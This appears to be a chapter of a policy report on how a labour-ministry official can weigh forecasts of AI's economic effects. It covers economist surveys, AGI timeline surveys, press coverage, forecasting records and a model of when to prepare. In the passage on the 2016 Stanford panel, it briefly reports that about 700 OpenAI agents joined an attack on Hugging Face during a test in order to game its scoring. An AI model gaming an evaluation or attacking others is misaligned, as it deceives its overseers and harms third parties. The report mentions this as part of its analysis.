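*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, part of the US central bank, and the Forecasting Research Institute, provides probabilities. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The questions took about eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted finished, and only two economists in the final sample came from the group of particularly well-known ones. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region changed the results little.

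Respondents received three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the *slow* scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the *moderate* scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the *rapid* scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The descriptions cover what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly firms would adopt it.

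On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. They then forecast the US economy, first taking all possibilities into account and then assuming each scenario had come true.

| Economists' median forecast for the US | Recent figure | 2050, all things considered | 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation | 62% (2026) | 58.3% | 55.0% |
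| Economic growth per year | 2.4% (2025) | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% (2023) | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Workers' share of national income | 55.5% (2025) | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Median household income, adjusted for inflation | $80,610 (2023) | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Economists forecast that labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, will fall from 62% to 58.3%. If AI progress is rapid, which they think is unlikely, they forecast a fall to 55%. The larger fall would be dramatic, and it is easy to quote without mentioning that it assumes rapid progress.

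Neither fall is due entirely to AI, because the population is also ageing. To separate the two effects, Karger and colleagues compare the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which economists expect participation of 59.2% in 2050. Participation falls by 7 points in the rapid scenario and by 2.8 points in the slow one. The 4.2-point difference is 60% of the fall in the rapid scenario, although the paper's summary says "roughly half". In a population of about 270 million people aged 16 and over, that difference is about 11 million people, which the team rounds down to 10 million lost jobs. They warn that worlds with fast and slow AI progress may also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate AI's effect.

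The paper does not apply the same subtraction to its overall forecast, but doing so gives a gap of 0.9 points (59.2% minus 58.3%), or about 2.4 million people. This figure is more suitable for a minister who wants to know what economists expect, since 10 million is what they fear might happen in a case they consider about 14% likely. Even the slow scenario is more pessimistic than the official US projection from the Congressional Budget Office, which expects participation to average 62.1% in the late 2040s.

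Medians also don't show how unsure the economists are. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions for 2050 in the rapid scenario, the middle 80% ran from about 45% to about 65% labor force participation. The pooled distribution gives roughly a one in seven chance that participation would fall below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

People planning retraining may be surprised that, if progress is rapid, economists expect office work to hold steady at about a fifth of the labour force until 2050. They expect skilled trades and industrial jobs to shrink from 13% to 8%, and care and service jobs to grow to 57%. The UK team expects office work to be automated first. The difference is probably due in part to the very capable robots in the survey's rapid scenario, so the survey's job figures should not be applied to the UK's Take-Off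 scenario. Unlike the economists, superforecasters and AI experts expect office jobs to decline in the rapid scenario.

No group predicted growth rates close to the figure of around 30% that some writers have discussed, or the 70% in Plan A. AI experts came closest, with 5.3% a year by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to past trends because the survey displayed historical data prominently. The survey also closed before METR measured the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Evidence of faster AI progress might not have changed the economic forecasts much, though, since a related panel questioned in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely but gave about the same economic forecasts.

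### What the forecasters disagree about

Economists could disagree about jobs in 2050 because they expect different AI or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. An earlier analysis by Tom Cunningham had concluded that people disagree mainly about the AI. To find out, Karger and colleagues split the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread, into parts. If Y is the participation rate and S is the scenario, then

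Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]).

The first term is the average spread of outcomes within a scenario. The second is the spread caused by not knowing which scenario will occur. Each term can be divided again into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the disagreement between them.

Each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen in a given scenario makes up 56.7% of the variance in forecasts of labor force participation in 2050. Disagreement between economists about what would happen in a given scenario makes up 39.7%, and each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur makes up about 3.5%. Disagreement about how fast AI will progress makes up only 0.2%, so economists who agreed completely about that would still disagree about jobs.

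The 0.2% probably understates how much views about AI matter. Respondents gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and their overall forecast, so the team had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios. The middle half of the economists put the chance of slow progress between 17% and 60%, but with the scenarios combined, the effects of that disagreement count as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues add that respondents may have imagined different AI when reading the same description. They think this had a limited effect, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

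The main conclusion still seems sound, and it fits the contrast between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy in the UK scenarios. Data on how firms use AI, and on whether people who lose their jobs find new ones, are more relevant to the economists' disagreement than better AI forecasts would be.

### Which policies economists and the public support

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies for the United States. The most popular among economists, with 71.8% in favour, was a retraining scheme that would give displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for up to two years. They expected it to raise labour force participation by half a percentage point by 2030, or more than a million people. More generous unemployment insurance had 62.3% support, although the median economist expected it to have no effect on growth or participation. Some valued it as a way to keep society stable.

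The public also liked retraining but was much more willing than economists to support more extensive policies. A guaranteed federal job paying at least $15 an hour had the support of 57.1% of the public and 13.7% of economists, even though economists expected it to raise participation more than any other policy. For a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, paid for by a 15% sales tax, 47.9% of the public were in favour and 30.3% against. Among economists, 37.4% were in favour and 38.2% against, mainly because opponents thought it would discourage work and that the tax would hold back the economy.

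The public supported the job guarantee about four times as often as economists did, even though it expected slightly higher participation in 2050, so different forecasts cannot explain this gap. A ministry would therefore probably not win the public over to its policies by explaining the economists' forecasts. The public sample came from an online recruitment service and the team did not reweight it, so the exact percentages may not hold for all Americans.

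The official should also be careful about citing the 71.8% as support for her programme. Respondents said whether they favoured each policy without assuming any particular scenario, so their support for retraining reflects the future they expect. When they considered rapid progress, in which the most people would need retraining, several economists doubted that people could retrain as fast as AI advanced.

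### How the press relays the reports

The minister is more likely to see a newspaper article than a working paper. Coverage of the BCG study shows how a scenario can come to be presented as a prediction, beginning with BCG's own publicity. The report says plainly that its scenarios are not forecasts. BCG's press release (2026) omitted that sentence and listed figures from the scenarios as "findings", though it quoted one author saying that nobody can predict exactly what 2050 will look like. The BCG Henderson Institute, which produced the study, says in its online introduction to the scenarios that it is possible to "identify what's probable". Lang (2026), in *Beyond Tomorrow*, a newsletter with the same title as the report, describes an AI paradise and a global collapse as "tail risks", meaning extreme outcomes with a low probability. Journalists who read this material had some reason to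 think that the study was about likelihood.

Two Croatian articles went further. Forbes Croatia's *Svijet bi mogao krenuti u četiri različita smjera* says the BCG research shows that the best and worst of these futures are "equally possible" by 2050. Lider's *Radit ćemo tri dana tjedno* has nearly the same sentence and cites a press release, so the wording may have come from there. Lang and colleagues introduce all four scenarios as plausible, but plausible scenarios can have very different probabilities. Both articles did include the full range of growth rates.

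The Czech magazine Euro.cz correctly explained that BCG had not chosen the four most likely futures, but then asked Czech economists which one was most likely. One leaned towards Battling Blocs, and another expected a mixture of AI Abundance and Climate Coalition. A hurried reader could easily mistake these opinions for results of the study. Forbes Croatia ranks Digital Darwinism as the worst scenario, while Euro.cz considers Battling Blocs even more pessimistic.

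Euro.cz also reports that the volume of international trade in Battling Blocs would fall from about 60 to 35 percent, without saying that these are shares of world GDP. Because the world economy grows to 1.6 times its present size in that scenario, the amount of trade would fall by only about 4 percent. According to the headline of an article in the Colombian magazine Semana, *La economía mundial podría triplicarse o volver a niveles de la guerra*, the world economy itself might return to Cold War levels, although no BCG scenario has it shrinking. The article gives the correct figure, but people who read only the headline will not see it.

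The verb "discovered" can have a similar effect. It appears in the standfirst of Il Sole 24 Ore's *Guerre, AI e clima nel 2050* (2026), which seems to be about the same study, to describe what six researchers found out about the world in 2050. The word suits a trend found in historical data, but not a treaty of 2035, which researchers have to invent.

Coverage of the UK report was better at keeping the "not a prediction" label, perhaps because the Government Office for Science repeats it so often. Londonderry Chamber, a business association in Northern Ireland, kept the label, linked to the original and advised firms to plan for several futures. But its table of "The Five AI Futures" gives the scenarios different names, such as "AI Everywhere" and "Fragmented World", and descriptions that match the originals only loosely. It also told members that the scenarios consistently point to changing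 job roles rather than the wholesale replacement of workers, which does not fit Transformation Economy, a scenario with recession-level unemployment.

The Indian newspaper Financial Express also stressed that the UK report makes no predictions, but it named none of the five scenarios. It mentioned one with rapid AI progress, widespread job losses and economic tensions, which seems to combine Transformation Economy with Take-Off. The article opened with warnings from AI researchers about human extinction, which do not come from the UK report. The newspaper was more cautious than the report in writing that AI "could" have a profound impact by 2030, whereas the government's chief scientific adviser wrote in her foreword that it clearly will.

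Neither Londonderry Chamber nor Financial Express mentions that the scenarios assume no new action by the UK government, which for a minister is the most serious omission.

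## Checking how far a forecast can be trusted

Journalists have often removed a forecast's conditions by the time it reaches the minister, so she has to go back to the original. She needs to check exactly what the authors forecast, on what condition, who they are, how well such forecasts have done before, and how much the answer depends on the wording of the question. She should start with the first of these, because a forecast of the wrong event is no use to her, even if its authors have a good record.

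### What exactly the authors forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

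The labour ministry's problems could begin well before AI reaches that level. A firm can cut half its bookkeepers once AI does routine bookkeeping cheaply, even if the best tax lawyers still outperform every system. The problems could also begin later, since few firms will replace a clerk with software that costs five times as much as the clerk.

Under a less demanding definition of AGI, people can conclude that it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. In that poll, 22.3% thought AGI already existed. The poll is too small to show what researchers in general believe, but under the panel's definition, anyone who gave that answer would be claiming that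 AI already outperforms the best lawyers and economists.

The official also has to know whether a date refers to a capability or to its effects. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from when it is widely deployed and when it has measurable effects on society. Computer scientists usually forecast the capability and economists the effects. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

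### On what condition the forecast holds

The panel's date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. The institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. It then asked when this would happen, if it happened at all, and the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To get the overall chance of AGI by some year t, the official multiplies the two:

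P(by t) = P(before 2100) × P(by t, if before 2100).

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and a straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065 reaches 50% at about 2057. "Median 2050" therefore does not mean an even chance by 2050, and the official would be wrong to tell her minister that experts think AGI more likely than not by then.

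These products are only approximate, because the median of a product is generally not the product of the medians. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 90%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 30%, 90% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panellist's two answers gives chances of AGI by 2050 of 27%, 72% and 20%, and the median of those is 27%. Readers can't tell how far off the 40% is without the individual answers.

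The question is also about agreement among panellists, so someone who is sure AGI will arrive by 2050 but expects experts to argue about it for years would give a later date.

The panel also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, a question that may suit the ministry better. It used a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to the top two levels, which start at a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture and are close to what this report calls transformative AI. The corresponding figure for AGI is about 20% by 2039. The first figure is an average and the second is a product of medians, so they are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that some experts expect AI to transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.

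Other forecasts come with conditions that are easier to miss. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the best-known surveys of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the paper calls *high-level machine intelligence*. They had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A war that cut off the supply of advanced chips would probably break that condition. It is less clear whether an agreed slowdown of the kind Amodei has called for would break it, so the official cannot tell whether the forecast date allows for one.

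### Who made the forecast

AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and the results of a further survey came out in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

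| Survey | Even chance that AI can do all tasks | Years ahead | Even chance that AI can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The 2042 estimate comes from answers that researchers gave in December 2024, before they had seen any of the following two years' progress. An official who reads "published September 2026" may mistake it for a current estimate.

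The low response rate of 10% would matter most if people with strong views about AGI were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues checked for this in the 2023 survey and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But researchers at the leading AI companies, who know the most about unreleased systems, are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds its sample.

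They also have a financial interest in the answer. A company raising money benefits if investors believe its product will soon do most human work. In a series of interviews about AI risk, Google DeepMind researcher Mary Phuong herself invited suspicion because the company pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Campaigners have interests too. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that made the interviews, found interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

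Evidence that money biases the forecasts themselves is mixed. In the first three rounds of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, in 2025, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between the groups showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the comparison is weak evidence about the people with the most at stake. The heads of those companies have made far more aggressive forecasts. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. METR's findings at Anthropic almost a year after that deadline suggest that this did not happen.

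Commercial interest can also distort the test results that independent forecasters rely on. Sarma and colleagues recount how OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The version of a model that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Sarma and colleagues conclude that forecasting bodies should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Their own report doesn't quite meet that standard, since language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, though human researchers directed and checked the work.

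The official still has reason to consider company forecasts, because companies know things that outsiders do not. She can give more weight to a company's claim if someone without a stake has checked it, or if it goes against the company's interest.

AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues point out about their own respondents. Superforecasters know less about AI, though they forecast well, at least over short periods. No past cases show which kind of expertise matters more for forecasting AGI.

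The public expects slower AI progress than superforecasters or experts do. Panellists estimated when AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median estimates of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Many taxpayers may therefore think it is too early for a programme that experts consider prudent.

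### What the record shows

Nobody has a track record on AGI itself, because it has not arrived. The available record covers failed early predictions, predictions about narrower abilities, and long-range forecasting in other fields.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. According to Sarma and colleagues, they found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were writing. That should make the official wary, because the latest AI Impacts date was 18 years ahead when researchers gave it, and the panel's is 24 years ahead. But forecasters who always said "in 20 years" would have moved their date one year later every year, whereas respondents to the AI Impacts surveys moved theirs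 19 years earlier over eight years.

All three revisions in the table moved the date for all tasks earlier. If forecasters make full use of the evidence, nobody should be able to predict whether their next revision will be earlier or later, so this pattern suggests that the earlier respondents set their dates too late. However, three revisions are few, and each survey had different respondents.

Forecasters have underestimated some recent AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists spent months debating long-term dangers and also answered near-term questions that could later be scored. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal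 standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several other AI tests. The specialists' forecasts about AI were better than the superforecasters' but still poor.

Mathematics has surprised the institute's newer panel as well. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would help substantially to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, appeared about a year later. If mathematicians accept it, the sceptical quarter will have been badly wrong, and even the optimists may not have expected it so soon. One event cannot prove a 30% estimate wrong, but together with the tournament's results, it gives reason to suspect that forecasters underestimate AI where answers are easy to check.

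Predictions about AI in the physical world have erred in the other direction. In 2016 a panel convened by Stanford University published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, which described how AI might change a typical North American city. The panel expected self-driving transport to become commonplace soon and city dwellers to own fewer cars as a result. At the end of 2024 driverless cars still made only about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips. The panel was too optimistic about the speed of change, although its predictions could still come true by 2030.

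The same panel was too cautious about software. It described AI as a collection of tools for particular tasks, each requiring years of dedicated research. By 2026 hundreds of millions of people were using general-purpose systems that write, program and translate. The panel also thought it unlikely that anyone would soon develop machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own. Whether today's agents have such goals is debatable, but SMARTmania reports that in July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to game it. An official who had relied on the Stanford report in 2016 would have prepared for the loss of driving jobs and been surprised by the changes in office work.

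The AI Impacts surveys show a similar mixture. The forecast date for AI to do all tasks moved earlier after 2016, but Grace and colleagues found that by 2023 the dates had moved later for 15 of the 18 individual tasks also judged in 2016. The 2023 respondents also expected truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants to be automated later than the 2016 respondents had, but AI researchers earlier.

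*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, which is probably the most quoted number about AI and jobs. They had AI researchers judge whether 70 occupations could be automated, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. The 47% was the share of workers in occupations whose estimated probability of automation was above 0.7, and which might be automatable "perhaps" within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne estimated what machines might be able to do and did not try to forecast how many jobs firms would cut, but many readers took the figure as a prediction that almost half of all jobs would disappear.

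Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate depended heavily on treating each occupation as a unit. In a 2016 study for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked instead at the tasks that individual workers reported doing, which vary widely within an occupation, and found that only about 9% of US jobs were highly automatable. Frey and Osborne also treated creative and social intelligence as barriers to automation, and AI that writes and converses has since weakened that assumption. So their estimate is a poor guide to how many people need retraining, and their ranking of occupations is out of date.

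AI 2027 is unusual because its predictions are specific enough to check. When the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with events, it judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. This is a respectable result for such an aggressive forecast, but the project graded its own work, and the early predictions were the easiest to get right.

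The authors' dates have also moved both ways. Sarma and colleagues note that Kokotajlo shifted his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update by the group titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, is a different event from AGI, so the dates are not directly comparable. Willingness to revise is a virtue in a forecaster, but a ministry whose programme takes five years to reach workers cannot decide when to begin by relying on a source whose dates move by about three years within a year.

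The most relevant evidence from outside AI comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 experts over about two decades. On average they did little better than simple rules such as "things will stay as they are", and their accuracy fell towards chance for events several years away. Tetlock and others later showed that some generalists forecast consistently well, but mainly on questions settled within about a year.

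Tetlock and colleagues (2023) then scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Long-range forecasting is therefore not always hopeless, but both questions concern slow changes with many past cases, while nobody has observed the arrival of AGI. The cases in which specialists did well are far more like forecasting how many workers will reach retirement age by 2040 than like forecasting AGI.

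Together, these records suggest moving AI dates earlier for tasks that software can do and a computer can check, and later for robots, vehicles and changes in how firms work. The official's programme depends on both kinds of progress.

### How much the wording matters

The last column of the AI Impacts table shows how much the date can depend on the question. In 2023, some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answers gave an even chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every occupation, and their answers gave an even chance by 2116. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that different participants answered the two questions, so individual researchers did not contradict themselves. But both groups came from the same pool, and an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the two dates would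 be expected to be closer.

Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap. They point out that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume no major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents also had to consider four specific occupations and name one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgeons, for example, may have made full automation seem further away. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expected people to have AI that could do everything better and then hardly use it for generations. Slow adoption can't be the whole explanation, because both questions were about what machines could do, and the one about occupations included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

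Even careful readers have misunderstood this instruction. Sarma and colleagues write that the date for all occupations requires economic deployment as well as capability. An official who relied on their summary would conclude that researchers expect firms to take seven decades to adopt machines that can do everything, and would find the mistake only by reading the original question.

Even a small change in how a question is asked can move the forecast date. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. It asked the other half for the chance that the event would happen within a set number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. When the event was AI being able to do all tasks, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away. The published date combines the two, so it doesn't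 represent either group well.

Statisticians also have to fit a curve to each respondent's three points and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps require judgement. The narrow confidence interval around the 2023 result can also mislead readers. It is narrow because more people responded, which made the estimate of average opinion more precise, and not because researchers agree more than they did before.

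A dispute about the Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows how wording can affect both the answers and what they mean. In 2025 the institute gave panellists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, much like those Karger and colleagues gave economists. A critic objected that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, such as AI that writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student. Someone who expected AI to stall had no suitable option, and calling so much progress "slow" might have led everyone to expect more.

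One of the report's authors replied that panellists chose the scenario that matched best, so the slow one also covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The author added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers less careful, and that other questions covered extreme outcomes better. This is a fair defence of the question, but it does not justify reading the result as the chance that everything in the slow scenario will come true.

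The critic's other, more damaging objection was that the institute had presented a predicted share of votes as a probability. The institute had reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but it had asked them what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match. The two can differ, since an election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. The author defended the method, which lets the institute reward accurate forecasters even when the outcome is a matter of opinion. The institute nevertheless changed its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

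Wording can have an extreme effect when probabilities are small. In a survey that the institute published in 2023, people who estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others, who answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. Most people have no practice in thinking about tiny probabilities, so the gap is better evidence about that difficulty than about forecasts of dates. Still, anyone who tells a minister that the public sees a 5% chance of extinction should also report the median of 1 in 15 million.

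Before relying on a survey, the official can look for a second version of the question and check whether its answer would change her advice. Her advice would certainly differ between 2047 and 2116, so neither date is a sound basis for a decision about the next budget. The direction of change is more reliable, because both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 and again in the latest survey.

### When a forecast changes what it predicts

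An AI forecast can affect how AI develops. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law, which Gordon Moore himself called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". It began in 1965 as an observation by Moore, who later co-founded Intel, about how quickly the number of components on a chip was growing. The US semiconductor industry then built its technology roadmaps around it, and companies invested to keep up because they expected their competitors to do so.

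Forecasts of early AGI may work in a similar way. They attract investment and talented researchers, and they may persuade governments that they are in a race. If AGI then arrives early, the forecasters will look perceptive, even though it may have arrived early partly because people believed them. But investment cannot make an approach work if it lacks an essential idea, and disappointed investors may leave the field.

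A forecast can also prevent or hasten what it predicts. Suppose a labour ministry announces that half of all clerical jobs could disappear by 2035. If the government then retrains workers successfully and employers redesign jobs, unemployment may hardly rise, and critics will say the ministry exaggerated. If young people instead avoid clerical work, employers may run short of staff and automate sooner, which would make the forecast seem more accurate than it was.

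This makes it hard to learn from the record unless forecasters state what they assumed about policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which show how an outcome would change with different decisions. For the ministry, this could mean one estimate of clerical unemployment in 2035 with the retraining programme and one without it. The difference between them is the programme's expected effect, which is what the minister would be paying for. In 2035 an auditor could check only the estimate for the policy the government had chosen, and would have to judge the other against similar countries that had chosen differently.

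## Deciding whether to act now or wait

The official cannot get a reliable date for AGI from the surveys, but she may be able to advise her minister without one. The minister asked whether the decision could wait for the next budget, and the answer depends mainly on two lengths of time. *Lead time* is how long a measure takes to work after the government decides on it, which is five years for the retraining programme. *Warning time* is the time between the first evidence clear enough to act on and the harm itself. If the warning time is longer than the lead time, the government can wait for the warning and still be ready. But if clear signs of mass layoffs appear only three years ahead, a programme that starts then will reach workers two years late, whether the layoffs come in 2035 or 2050.

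### What a late warning costs

A small model with illustrative numbers shows when waiting is worth the risk. Let p be the chance that the danger arrives within the planning period, and q the chance that, if it does, the warning comes too late. Preparing costs K, and being caught unprepared costs D. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger never arrives, K if it arrives after a timely warning, and D if the warning is late. On average, waiting costs

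p[(1 − q)K + qD].

Preparing now costs K whatever happens. The two costs are equal when

q = K(1 − p) / [p(D − K)].

The numerator is the average amount that waiting saves, because the government avoids preparing for a danger that never comes. The denominator, multiplied by q, is the average extra loss from a late warning. With K = 10 and D = 200 (in billions, for example), the results are as follows.

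| Chance of the danger (p) | Preparing now is better if the chance of a late warning (q) exceeds | Average cost of waiting if q is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100%, so never | 3.4 |
| 8% | 61% | 5.4 |
| 20% | 21% | 13.4 |
| 30% | 12% | 20.1 |
| 50% | 5% | 33.5 |

If the danger has a 30% chance of occurring, preparing now is better than waiting once the chance of a late warning exceeds about 12%. If the danger has a 5% chance, waiting is never worse, even if the warning is certain to be late. The simple rule for buying a preventive measure gives the same 5% limit, because the cost of the measure is 5% of the damage it would prevent (K/D).

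The 8% and 20% in the table are the chances that superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, gave to a threefold acceleration of AI progress. The official should prepare now if she thinks a warning would come too late in more than 61% of cases, and wait if she thinks it would come too late in less than 21%. Which group is right affects her advice only if her estimate falls between those two figures.

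q is hard to estimate, and the evidence on AI is mixed. The length of software tasks that models can complete grew from minutes to hours in under two years, much less than the programme's lead time. But workers lose their jobs only after firms adopt the technology, which often takes years longer. The official must also allow for the time her own government needs to accept the evidence and pass a budget.

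The forecast date still matters. A late date lowers p because the danger is less likely to fall within the planning period. And if the danger is less than five years away, even a programme that starts today will be late.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

In the model, preparation prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the official has to replace D in the formula with half of D. At a 30% chance of danger, this raises the threshold for preparing now from 12% to 26%. Retraining schemes rarely help everyone who takes part, so this correction is likely to matter to her.

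The model also leaves out discounting, which gives future costs less weight than present ones. With a discount rate of 3% a year and the same 30% chance of danger, the threshold is about 15% if the danger is 5 years away and about 22% if it is 15 years away. Moving the date by ten years therefore changes the decision only for an official whose estimate of q lies between those two figures.

Finally, the model does not include false warnings. Suppose that in half of the cases where no danger is coming, a false warning convinces the government that it is. A government that waits will then often pay for preparation it does not need, and the threshold falls to about 6%. False warnings may also make ministers more likely to ignore a real one, which would raise q and make waiting riskier.

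The official can also start part of the programme now and wait on the rest. Suppose she spends 1 billion now on designing courses and passing the necessary law, and this shortens the lead time enough to cut q from 30% to 10%. At a 30% chance of danger, the average cost of waiting falls from 20.1 to 8.7 billion. Adding the 1 billion brings the total to 9.7 billion, slightly less than the cost of preparing fully now.

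### The value of keeping options open

In this model, the government learns only whether the danger is coming. In reality, it may also learn which jobs are at risk and which courses help. Economists call the benefit of being able to choose after learning such things *option value*. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea to environmental economics as quasi-option value.

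Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the basic case. The owner of a tract of land can develop it now or later, but cannot undo the development. Waiting leaves both choices open until the benefits are known. The option value is

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]).

The first term is the owner's average result if she chooses after learning the benefits, and the second is her average result if she makes the choice that looks better today. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns more can still make the choice she would have made without the information.

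Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that putting AI tutors in every secondary school is equally likely to bring a benefit of 100 or a harm of 80, and that schools could not reverse the decision. Introducing the tutors now is worth 10 on average. If an education ministry first learns which outcome to expect, it will introduce them only in the good case, which is worth 50 on average. The difference of 40 is the option value of waiting, so waiting is worthwhile as long as pupils lose less than 40 in the meantime.

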